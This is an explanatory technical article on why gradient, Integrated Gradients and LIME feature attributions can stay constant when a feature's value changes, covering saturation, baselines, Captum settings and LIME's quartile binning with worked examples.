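# Why gradient-based and LIME feature attributions can stay constant when a feature's value changes

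## What a feature attribution is supposed to say about one prediction

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each input mattered for a single prediction. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's output might attach such a list to the refusal, with a large negative score for the applicant's account balance and a small positive one for her age. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs, have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores. Three of the best known are the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the given input; Integrated Gradients, which combines slopes at points between that input and a reference input; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on artificial inputs. For some models and settings, these methods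 can give a feature the same score regardless of its value. What the scores measure determines when this happens and whether it matters.

The model is usually written as a function f(x1, ..., xm) that takes m numbers, the features, and returns one number, such as a price or a probability. A datapoint is the input x whose prediction someone wants explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for f(x) among the features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from a broad definition, in which an attribution method is any rule that takes a datapoint and a model and returns a number for each feature, so a rule that ignored the datapoint would qualify. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, uses a stricter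 definition, in which each score must be the feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a second input, the baseline.

### Slopes and reference values

The slope of f in feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi, the rate at which the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For f(x) = x², the slope at x = 3 is 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. At x = 1 the slope is 2. In a linear model, the slope is the same at every datapoint. For example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5 always has slope 3 in x1.

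A piecewise-linear model uses different linear formulas in different regions of the input space. Networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, are piecewise linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-unit example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Below x = 1 this function equals x and has slope 1; above x = 1 it equals 1 and has slope 0. The flat part is an example of saturation, where raising a feature further no longer changes the output. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

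A reference value is the value a feature's current value is compared with. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to the price of a flat for every square metre. For a flat of 100 square metres, size contributes $200,000 to the price if the reference is zero, $40,000 if it is an average flat of 80 square metres, and minus $40,000 if it is the neighbour's flat of 120. The slope is $2,000 per square metre in all three cases. According to Sarpong and Commey, common references include an input of all zeros, the population mean and a draw from the training data. Some choice of reference is hard to avoid when assigning credit. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Their reference for an image classifier is a black image, which represents the cause's absence.

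### The sensitivity question and the contribution question

The slope measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the feature's value changed slightly. A feature's contribution is how much of the output is due to the feature having its present value rather than a reference value, or baseline. Calculating the contribution therefore requires a baseline as well as the model and the datapoint.

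*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates the two with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts she puts into two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the model predicts $115,000.

| | Amount | Slope | Contribution, baseline of zero |
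|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 |
| Second investment | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

(The paper prints the last figure as $1,000. That is a slip, since ten times $1,000 is $10,000, and only $10,000 brings the contributions to the paper's own total of $115,000.)

The second investment ranks higher by slope, by a factor of almost ten, while the first ranks higher by contribution, by a factor of slightly more than ten. Both rankings are correct because they answer different questions. An investor with one more dollar to place should compare the slopes, which she can do without knowing what she already holds. To explain where the $115,000 came from, she needs to know her holdings. Doubling the first investment to $200,000 raises its contribution to $210,000 but leaves its slope at 1.05. The contributions also depend on the baseline. Compared with a portfolio of $95,000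 in the first investment and nothing in the second, they are $5,250 and $10,000, so the second investment has the larger contribution as well as the larger slope.

On a linear model, the slope is all one needs to know about the model to calculate a feature's contribution, which is the slope times the feature's distance from its reference value. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats this as the canonical attribution for linear models. Ancona and colleagues add that the two kinds of score converge when the model is linear, but this cannot mean that the scores agree, because their own example is linear and the two scores rank the features in opposite orders. On other models, multiplying slope by distance can fail badly. In the saturated example above, a slope of 0 times a distance of 2 gives a contribution of 0 for a feature that raised the output by 1.

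The same split appears with images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph, correctly classified as "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A heatmap of slopes can highlight the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster, because repainting those pixels to show the hidden parts of the bird would probably raise the classification score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the difference as one between asking "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?". The sensitivity scores in that paper are squared slopes, and they add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at the datapoint. Contribution scores from Sundararajan and colleagues' method add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

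The gap between the two kinds of score varies from model to model. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, and computed scores for every pairing of input and output at 500 states. Slopes had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.02) with contribution scores that take zero as their implicit reference. Ignoring signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. Part of the gap probably arises because two of the three variables swing symmetrically about zero, so multiplying a slope by the variable's value flips its sign about half the time. Still, anyone who read one set of scores as an approximation to the other would have got the direction of influence wrong about half the time.

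People who receive explanations have different questions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, mention a loan applicant who wants to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would alter the predicted outcome. Both are asking about the effect of a change, though a larger one than the infinitesimal step that a slope describes. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also use a loan example, but in theirs the scores measure a feature's contribution, meaning how influential it was in the decision on a specific applicant.

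### Shapley values

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, is designed to answer the contribution question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average output over a reference population, then reveals the datapoint's feature values one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, this is the slope times the feature's distance from its population mean. If the average investor held $80,000 and $2,000 in the two investments above, the scores would be $21,000 and minus $10,000. These add up to $11,000, the amount by which the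 prediction exceeds the population average of $104,000. Versions of SHAP differ in what they assume about the features not yet revealed. The marginal version draws them from the population regardless of the revealed values, while the conditional version takes the revealed values into account. The names follow *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for the conditional version. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional version gave all seven non-zero scores.

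### Two meanings of "local"

Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions, because they describe very small changes around the datapoint, and call contributions relative to a baseline "global". Most authors use the words differently. Lundberg and Lee call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction. Higgs and colleagues do the same, and reserve "global" for a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The $105,000 in the investment example is therefore a global attribution in Ancona and colleagues' terms, but a local one under the more common usage.

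Papers also disagree about whether a linear model's slopes are local or global attributions. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the coefficients of a linear model as its "(global) attribution", while Ancona and colleagues use the coefficients 1.05 and 10 as their worked example of local attributions. Later papers have not settled on one usage. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies "global" to methods that decompose the difference from a baseline. *GANMEX* (2020), which generates baselines with a neural network, adopts Ancona and colleagues' division but classifies slope times input as "local", whereas they classify it as "global". *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a mathematics paper, lists gradients as "local sensitivity" and SHAP as "global relevance".

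"Saliency" is also ambiguous. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use it for the effect of each word on a language model's prediction and contrast it with sensitivity, whereas Higgs and colleagues use it for the plain gradient. So the claim that local explanations ignore a feature's value is often true if it refers to slopes, but false if it refers to every method that explains one datapoint.

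### What it means for a score to be constant

In the strictest sense, a feature's score is constant if it stays the same when that feature varies and the datapoint's other features are held fixed. In the investment model, for example, the slope is 1.05 whether the investor has one dollar or a million.

In a weaker form, the score is constant within a region and changes only when the feature crosses a boundary. The slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but 0 at x = 1.2. Someone who tried only the first three values might conclude that the slope was 1 everywhere.

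A feature's score can also change while its share of the total stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both. Raising either feature alone from zero leaves the output at zero, so the Shapley calculation, using that baseline in place of a population, divides the output equally between them. If x2 is fixed at 3 and x1 goes from 1 to 2, the output doubles and the score of x1 rises from 0.5 to 1, but its share remains one half. A bar chart scaled to add up to 100% would not change. Shares need a rule for negative scores, because scores such as 5 and −5 add up to zero, and dividing by zero is undefined. One option is to divide by the sum of the absolute values.

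Testing whether a feature's score responds to its value requires holding the other features fixed. In f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the slope in x1 equals x2, so it changes with x2 but not with x1. Two datapoints from a real dataset usually differ in many features at once, so different scores for x1 across a dataset do not establish that the score responds to x1.

The formal requirements that researchers place on attributions don't always prevent a feature's score from staying constant when its value changes. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. If the model has only one feature, that feature's score must change whenever the output does. With several features, the other scores could in principle change instead. Sundararajan and Najmi list a requirement that addresses the feature's value more directly, called demand monotonicity.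 If the output never falls as a feature increases, the feature's score should never fall either. The score is allowed to stay the same because a feature that the model ignores should score zero at every value, so a constant score satisfies this requirement too.

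## Gradients and Integrated Gradients: when the score ignores the value

The raw gradient of a feature is the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the datapoint. With the other features held fixed, it stays constant over a range of the feature's values exactly when the output is linear in the feature over that range. The output then has the form a + b·xi, where a and b can depend on the other features but not on xi, and the score is b throughout the range.

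A linear model has this form everywhere, so its raw gradient equals the feature's weight at every datapoint. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, describe gradients in deep networks as the natural analogue of the coefficients that practitioners inspect in linear models. The analogy also explains why the score ignores the feature's value, since a coefficient is part of the model and is the same for every input.

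### How far the gradient of a ReLU network stays constant

A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space. Once we know which hidden units are on, passing on a weighted sum of their inputs, and which are off, every layer reduces to a weighted sum, and so does the whole network. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used this to rewrite a trained network as a collection of linear classifiers, each of which holds in one convex region of the input space. All datapoints in a region share the same coefficients.

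In the small network f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) − ReLU(x1 − 6), at the datapoint x1 = 4, x2 = 1, the first unit's input is 3 and the second's is −2. Only the first unit is on, so the slope in x1 is 3. With x2 held at 1, the first unit switches off when x1 falls to 1, and the second switches on when x1 rises to 6, which lowers the slope to 2. Between 1 and 6, the output rises from 0 to 15 while the raw gradient stays at 3.

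The same arithmetic works for any ReLU network. Dividing a unit's sum by its slope with respect to the feature gives the distance the feature must move before the unit switches, and the nearest switch in each direction marks the end of the region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the corresponding distance for moving the input in any direction, which is 2 in the example. They also prove that if the same units are on at two inputs, the network is linear on the whole line between them, so checking the two ends of a range is enough. The converse fails because neighbouring regions sometimes have the same coefficients.

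The regions can be small in large networks. Lee and colleagues describe the derivatives of deep networks as "inherently unstable" and propose a training method that enlarges the regions around the training data. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the average size of the boundary between regions grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Larger networks should therefore tend to have shorter stretches of constant gradient. Networks built from smooth units such as tanh have no such regions, and their gradients usually change continuously.

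The gradient also depends on which output one explains. The linear formulas of Chu and colleagues apply to a classifier's raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose a two-class model has the raw score z = 2·x1 + x2 and the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of z in x1 is always 2. The slope of p in x1 is 2·p·(1 − p), which is 0.5 at z = 0 but only about 0.035 at z = 4. But the slope of p in x2 is always half as large, so a chart of percentages would give x1 two-thirds of the total at every datapoint.

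### Saturation, the problem that motivated Integrated Gradients

A constant slope is fine if you want to know the slope. It is misleading if you read it as the feature's contribution, and most misleading when the model's output is saturated.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) looked for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs from black (α = 0) to normal (α = 1) and recorded the score of the winning class along the way. The score levelled off for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. The scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax can't be the whole explanation. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997.

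*Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post about the same research on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, measures the problem on a photograph of a fireboat. The network's score was 0.999961, but the products of each pixel value and its gradient added up to 0.000046. According to the post, a gradient in effect compares the image with a baseline that is "too close" to it, so the comparison stays within the flat part of the function.

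### Building the formula

Integrated Gradients compares the datapoint x with a distant baseline x′ and collects slopes on the way from one to the other. The route is a straight line, x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xi − xi′)·dα. That movement changes the output by the slope in feature i, at that point of the route, times the distance moved. Adding up these small changes over the whole route gives the feature's score:

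IGi(x) = (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature i along the path. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

Completeness holds because the output's change at each step is the sum of the changes due to each feature, so the scores over the whole route must add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues require the model to be continuous and to have a slope almost everywhere. Networks of ReLU or sigmoid units meet this requirement, but a model with a hard threshold does not.

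On the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to x and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the Integrated Gradients score is 1, which equals the increase in the output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. This check catches sums with too few points, which can miss the short stretch of the route where a saturated model's output changes.

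The 2016 paper also compared Integrated Gradients with raw gradients on 150 images, by deleting up to 5,000 of the highest-ranked pixels from each. Deleting the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score more than deleting those that raw gradients ranked highest. The paper warns that images altered this way look unnatural, so the score might fall for that reason alone. The evidence from saturation is stronger because it doesn't depend on judging which pixels ought to matter.

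### On a linear model the score varies

In a linear model the slope in feature i is the weight wi at every point of the route. The average gradient is therefore wi too, and the score is

IGi(x) = wi·(xi − xi′)

For f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 3 when its value is 1, 6 when it is 2 and 30 when it is 10. The raw gradient is 3 in all three cases. So the claim that gradient-based attributions ignore a feature's value on linear models holds for the raw gradient but not for standard Integrated Gradients.

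The same formula holds for a ReLU network if the baseline and the datapoint lie in the same linear region, because the region is convex and so contains the straight path between them. Some trained networks come close to being linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and three other contribution methods coincide on linear models when the baseline is zero. They found that the methods also almost coincided on a shallow network that classified film reviews, and concluded that the network had learned a nearly linear function of the words.

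### Leaving out the multiplication

Integrated Gradients does become constant on a linear model if the software returns only the average gradient. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, documents the `multiply_by_inputs` setting that controls this on its *Integrated Gradients* page. The default, True, gives the standard method. With False, Captum returns the average gradient, which on a linear model is the weight wi at every datapoint.

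The setting's name is slightly misleading because the factor it controls is the input minus the baseline. This equals the input only when the baseline is zero, which is Captum's default. Following Ancona and colleagues, the documentation calls the version with the factor "global" and the version without it "local", so a user who picks "local" to explain one prediction would get the average gradient. Captum can also report how far the sum of the scores is from f(x) − f(x′), but this check is meaningless for average gradients, which have no reason to add up to that difference.

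If Integrated Gradients gives constant scores on a linear model, this setting is the first thing to check. With the multiplication in place, the score of any feature with a non-zero weight in that model changes with the feature's value.

### Additive models

An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, plus a constant: f(x) = c + g1(x1) + ... + gm(xm). Each function can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but the effect of one feature never depends on another. For these models, we can state exactly when the score is constant.

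The slope of f in feature i is gi′(xi), the slope of that feature's own function. (The prime on g marks a derivative, while xi′ is still the baseline value.) Inserting this into the formula gives

IGi(x) = (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ gi′(xi′ + α(xi − xi′)) dα

Now let t = xi′ + α(xi − xi′), which runs from xi′ to xi as α runs from 0 to 1. Since dt = (xi − xi′)·dα, the factor in front disappears into the integral:

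IGi(x) = ∫ gi′(t) dt, from xi′ to xi, = gi(xi) − gi(xi′)

The second term doesn't depend on the datapoint, so as xi varies, the score changes by the same amount as gi. On an additive model, standard Integrated Gradients therefore gives a constant score on exactly the ranges where gi is flat, which are the ranges where changing the feature's value doesn't change the output.

This holds for a much larger family of methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers any method that is complete and sensitive, where "sensitive" means that a feature the model ignores always scores zero. If a model uses only feature j, every other feature must score zero, so by completeness feature j must score the entire difference f(xj) − f(xj′). Suppose the method is also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. An additive model is a sum of one-feature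 models, so any method with all three properties must give feature i the score gi(xi) − gi(xi′).

The raw gradient, gi′(xi), is constant wherever gi is straight, whether flat or steep. The average gradient, (gi(xi) − gi(xi′))/(xi − xi′), is the slope of the line from the baseline point to the current point on the graph of gi. It stays constant if the current point remains on the same line through the baseline point as xi changes.

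### A feature with a cap

The function f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + x2 adds two features but counts the first only up to 1. With a baseline of zero for both features and x2 held at 3, the three scores for x1 at three different values of x1 are as follows.

| x1 | Output | Raw gradient | Average gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
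| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

At x1 = 0.5, the whole route lies below the cap, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is 1 and the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The slope is 1 for half of the route at x1 = 2 and for a tenth of it at x1 = 10, so the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 10 × 0.1 = 1.

Integrated Gradients is constant above the cap, where the output no longer changes with x1. The average gradient, which is the version without the multiplication, keeps falling there as x1 increases. Below the cap, the output rises at a steady rate, so the average gradient stays at 1 while Integrated Gradients rises with x1.

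This is true of every model, because Integrated Gradients equals the average gradient times xi − xi′. When xi varies, the average gradient and this product can both stay constant only if the average gradient is zero. So if a feature has a constant non-zero score under one variant, its score under the other must change.

The average gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when x1 rises from 2 to 10 only because the same output increase of 1 is spread over a longer path. The output and the slope at the datapoint stay the same. A reader who took the average gradient for a sensitivity would think the model had become less responsive to x1, when it had already stopped responding once x1 reached 1.

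### When features interact

Without additivity the score for one feature can depend on the values of the others, and the link between a flat score and a flat output breaks in both directions. For a smooth model, one can differentiate the Integrated Gradients formula with respect to xi and integrate by parts. The score then changes with xi at the rate

∂f/∂xi (x) − Σj≠i (xj − xj′) × ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj dα

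where the second derivatives are taken along the route. The first term is the raw gradient at the datapoint. Each second derivative measures how much the slope in xi changes as xj changes, and it is zero if the two features don't interact. The score is constant where the two terms cancel.

Saturation alone is therefore not enough to keep the score constant. For f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1), with a baseline of zero and x2 = 1, each feature scores 0.5 when x1 = 1. The output stays at 1 as x1 rises from 1 to 3, but the score for x1 rises to 0.75 and the score for x2 falls to 0.25. This happens because x1 now contributes a larger share of the sum on the path from the baseline to the cap of 1.

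The opposite failure is more worrying. In f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 with x2 = 2, the output is 2·x1, so x1 matters. Suppose the baseline is x1′ = 0 and x2′ = −2, which is possible if x2 is a standardised feature that takes both signs. The slope in x1 then rises from −2 to 2 along the path and averages zero. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x1 a score of zero whatever its value, and x2 gets all of the 2·x1. Completeness still holds. With a baseline of zero for both features, the score for x1 would be x1·x2/2, which changes with x1, as it should.

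The score can also jump when the output barely changes. For min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller feature, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. If x2 = 3 and x1 rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the output rises only from 2.9 to 3, but the score for x1 drops from 2.9 to 0 and stays at 0 for all higher values of x1.

### Shares that stay constant along a ray

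Percentages add another way for scores to look constant. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derived a closed formula for one-layer models, which apply a single function A to a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression is one example. At any point of the route, the slope in feature i is wi times the slope of A, and the slope of A is the same for all features. The scores are therefore proportional to wi·(xi − xi′), and completeness settles their total:

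IGi(x) = (f(x) − f(x′)) × wi·(xi − xi′) / Σj wj·(xj − xj′)

A feature's share is its weighted distance from the baseline divided by the sum of all the features' weighted distances. If every feature's distance from the baseline is multiplied by the same factor, the factor cancels and the shares stay the same. For example, with weights of 2 and 1, a baseline of zero and the datapoint (3, 2), the weighted distances are 6 and 2, so the shares are 75% and 25%. At (6, 4) the distances are 12 and 4, which give the same shares. If only x1 doubles, from 3 to 6, the distances are 12 and 2, and x1's share rises to about 86%.

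So a chart of percentages can be identical for two customers when every feature value is ten times larger for one than for the other, even though the output and the unscaled scores differ. Deep ReLU networks behave the same way if they have no bias terms and the baseline is zero. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor switches no unit on or off, so the slopes stay the same and every score is multiplied by that factor.

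### The choice of baseline

A feature at its baseline value always scores zero under standard Integrated Gradients, because the first factor of the formula, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* labels "Difference from baseline", is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including the pixels of a black cat. If a loan applicant's bank account is empty and the baseline is zero, her balance scores zero even if the model refused the loan because the account was empty. With a baseline of $2,000, the same balance could have a large negative score.

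This zero is constant in a different sense from the others, because it persists however the *other* features change but usually disappears once the feature itself changes. The average gradient is not forced to zero in this way, because it is not multiplied by the difference.

In an additive model, the baseline enters a feature's score only through gi(xi′), so changing it shifts all of that feature's scores by the same amount and leaves the flat ranges where they were. If the baseline for the capped feature is 3 instead of 0, its scores at 0.5, 2 and 10 become −0.5, 0 and 0. When features interact, whether the score responds at all can depend on the baseline, as with the product x1·x2.

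Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, objects that people still choose baselines largely by rule of thumb. He argues that an explanation should show why the model made this prediction rather than a neutral one, which for regression means the average outcome. The average input often produces a prediction far from neutral. Suppose the capped feature equals 0 for half of the population and 2 for the other half. Its average is 1, where it adds 1 to the output, but its average effect on the output is 0.5. Measured from the average input, a person with x1 = 2 gets a score of zero for the feature, even though the feature gives them a higher prediction than it gives half of the population. Hentschel proposes computing Integrated Gradients from many real inputs whose predictions are close to neutral and averaging the results. This makes the baseline easier to defend, but the scores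 for an additive model keep their flat range, because averaging over baselines only shifts them again.

### How close other complete methods come to gradient times input

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* extends its argument from additive models to any model with continuous second derivatives. For every complete, sensitive and linear method, and any point x0 in the input space,

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xi (x0) × (xi − xi′) + remainder

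The remainder is the method's score for the curved part of the model, which is what is left after subtracting the linear approximation at x0. A linear model has no curved part, so every method with the three properties must give wi·(xi − xi′), which changes with xi whenever wi is non-zero. The raw gradient can stay constant because it isn't complete.

The paper then bounds the remainder by a multiple of the model's greatest curvature, and concludes that such methods yield attributions similar to gradient times input. The bound assumes that a small change in the model's outputs changes the scores by at most a proportional amount. Integrated Gradients violates this assumption when there are two or more features. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(10,000·(x1 − x2)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01, but at the datapoint (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it adds 100 to one score and −100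 to the other. Integrated Gradients does satisfy a similar bound. If x0 is the datapoint, the remainder for feature i is at most half the greatest curvature, times |xi − xi′|, times the straight-line distance from baseline to datapoint.

Neither bound helps much with saturation. A cap has a corner, and the more closely a smooth function approximates that corner, the greater its curvature must be, so the bound grows without limit. The paper extends its result to ReLU networks by smoothing them in this way, but the guarantee that the remainder is small no longer holds. For the capped feature at x1 = 10, the slope at the datapoint times the distance is 0 and the required score is 1, so the remainder is the whole score. The fireboat photograph is almost as extreme. The similarity to gradient times input holds for models that are close to linear between baseline and datapoint, but we can't assume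 it for others.

### Scores for a network's internal activations

Integrated Gradients can also measure how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to a unit deeper in the network. It then uses the earlier layer's activations, the numbers its units output, in place of the input features. Captum's version for hidden layers has the same multiplication setting, which multiplies by the layer's activations minus its activations at the baseline. All the cases above apply here too. For instance, a unit whose activation equals its baseline value scores zero.

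The best argument for using Integrated Gradients here is that, whichever axes we choose, it gives no credit to a coordinate that equals its baseline value. This matters because an input feature such as age has its own meaning, but a layer's activations form a vector, and there is often no obvious reason to prefer one set of axes for describing it. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the activations are (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the first points straight at the activations, their coordinates become (5, 0). Only the first coordinate now differs from the baseline, so it should receive all the credit. Integrated Gradients guarantees this because its straight route stays on the first axis. A curved route leaves that axis, and on some models it gives credit to the second coordinate, even though that coordinate starts and ends at zero.

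Sundararajan and colleagues give a different argument for the straight route. Among methods that follow a single route, only the straight one always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. This argument does not rule out methods that average over several routes, such as the Shapley calculation, but the argument from coordinates does, if one accepts that the scores should not depend on the choice of axes.

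One can object that completeness is not worth having, and that slopes near the baseline have no bearing on what the network does at the datapoint. An alternative is ablation, which resets one activation to its baseline value and records the change in the output. For a single pair of units, ablation takes less compute, since it needs one extra run of the network where Integrated Gradients needs many. For all pairs of units in two layers, Integrated Gradients can take less, because one backward pass gives the slopes for every earlier unit at once. The two methods agree exactly on additive models, where resetting feature i changes the output by gi(xi) − gi(xi′), so the dispute is about how to divide the credit for interactions.

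The rotation that supports Integrated Gradients also shows that scores from one datapoint cannot reveal which directions the network uses repeatedly. At any single datapoint, one can choose axes so that the direction of the activations receives all the attribution. To find the directions the network uses repeatedly, one has to combine scores from many datapoints, for example by taking their root mean square. This gives one number for each pair of units, the same for every datapoint in the set. The number measures the strength of a connection in the network and does not explain any particular output.

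## LIME: how sampling and binning remove the value

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It needs only a model's outputs, so unlike gradients and Integrated Gradients, which need the model's slopes, it also works on models without useful slopes, such as decision trees. LIME generates artificial inputs, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the datapoint. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores.

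When the data are a table of numbers, LIME's default settings replace each number with a yes/no value for whether it lies in the same range as the datapoint's number. The resulting score is therefore not an estimate of the slope at the datapoint. A numerical feature keeps the same score as long as its value stays within one range, whether or not the model is linear.

### The default procedure for tables

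According to its documentation, the LIME package uses quartile bins, 5,000 artificial inputs and ridge regression by default. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero.

1. Cut each numerical feature at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, which gives four bins.
2. For each artificial input, draw one bin at random for each feature.
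3. Draw a value inside each chosen bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. Its mean and standard deviation are those of the training data in that bin.
4. Run the model on the resulting inputs.
5. For each input and each feature, record a 1 if the bin is the same as the datapoint's and a 0 if it is not.
6. Weight each input by the number of features whose bins match the datapoint's.
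7. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros.

Suppose a loan applicant is 41 and the bin for her age runs from 37 to 48. An artificial applicant aged 38 gets a 1 for age, while artificial applicants aged 49 and 80 get a 0. The bank's model receives the ages 38, 49 and 80, but the linear model that produces the scores receives only 1, 0 and 0. LIME labels the score for age with the range "37 < age ≤ 48", not her age.

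### Why the datapoint's value drops out

The cut points come from the training data, and so do the distributions from which LIME draws the values. The ones and zeros depend on the datapoint only through its bins, and the weights depend only on the ones and zeros. So if two datapoints share a bin on every feature, LIME gives them the same explanation, apart from the noise of random sampling. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived this result for any model whose outputs are bounded. They also tested it on a nonlinear model trained on wine data. They ran LIME on one wine and on a second datapoint drawn from the same bins, and found the two sets of scores indistinguishable apart from sampling noise.

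If one feature varies within its bin and the others stay fixed, the condition holds automatically. The scores of all the features then stay the same, including the scores of features that interact with the one that varies.

In the package's code, however, the first of the 5,000 inputs is the datapoint itself, with its true values (see Hugging Face's copy, *lime tabular*). The datapoint's value therefore has some influence, but only through that one input.

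A bin can be very wide. When the package assigns a datapoint to a bin, the highest bin has no upper limit, so a value far above anything in the training data gets the same score as one just above the 75th percentile. Repeated values also reduce the number of bins. If 90% of the people in the training data have no capital gains, all three percentiles are zero and only two bins remain, one for zero and one for anything above it, so gains of $1 and $1 million get the same score.

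LIME handles categorical features, such as a person's occupation, in a similar way but without dividing their values into bins. It samples a category and records whether that category matches the datapoint's. Each category is in effect its own bin, so two categories need not get the same score.

### The weights do not measure distance

The weights are supposed to make the explanation local. If k features of an artificial input fall outside the datapoint's bins, its weight is

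exp(−k / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width, a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. Only the number of mismatches counts. Suppose a feature has a bin edge at 0.674 and the datapoint's value is 0.70. An artificial input with the value 0.66 counts as a mismatch and loses weight, although it is only 0.04 away. One with the value 3.00 counts as a match and keeps its full weight.

Descriptions of the default width differ. The documentation and the code give 0.75·√m for m features, Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75·m), and their earlier paper on LIME gives 0.75·m. With ten features, these widths are about 2.4, 2.7 and 7.5. An input that matches the datapoint on no feature then gets a weight of 0.41, 0.51 or 0.91, compared with 1 for an input that matches on all of them. The width in the code gives 0.41, which is still a mild penalty. By default, LIME fits its linear model to inputs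 from the whole range of the training data, and those least like the datapoint count for about two-fifths as much as those most like it.

Suppose a model uses two features with four bins each, and returns 1 in one of the 16 resulting grid cells and 0 in the others. For a datapoint inside that cell, the formulas of Garreau and von Luxburg give the first feature a score of 0.34 at the package's default width. For a datapoint in the same bin on the first feature but a different bin on the second, the output is 0, and small changes to the features don't affect it. The first feature still scores 0.22, however far the datapoint is from the cell on the second feature.

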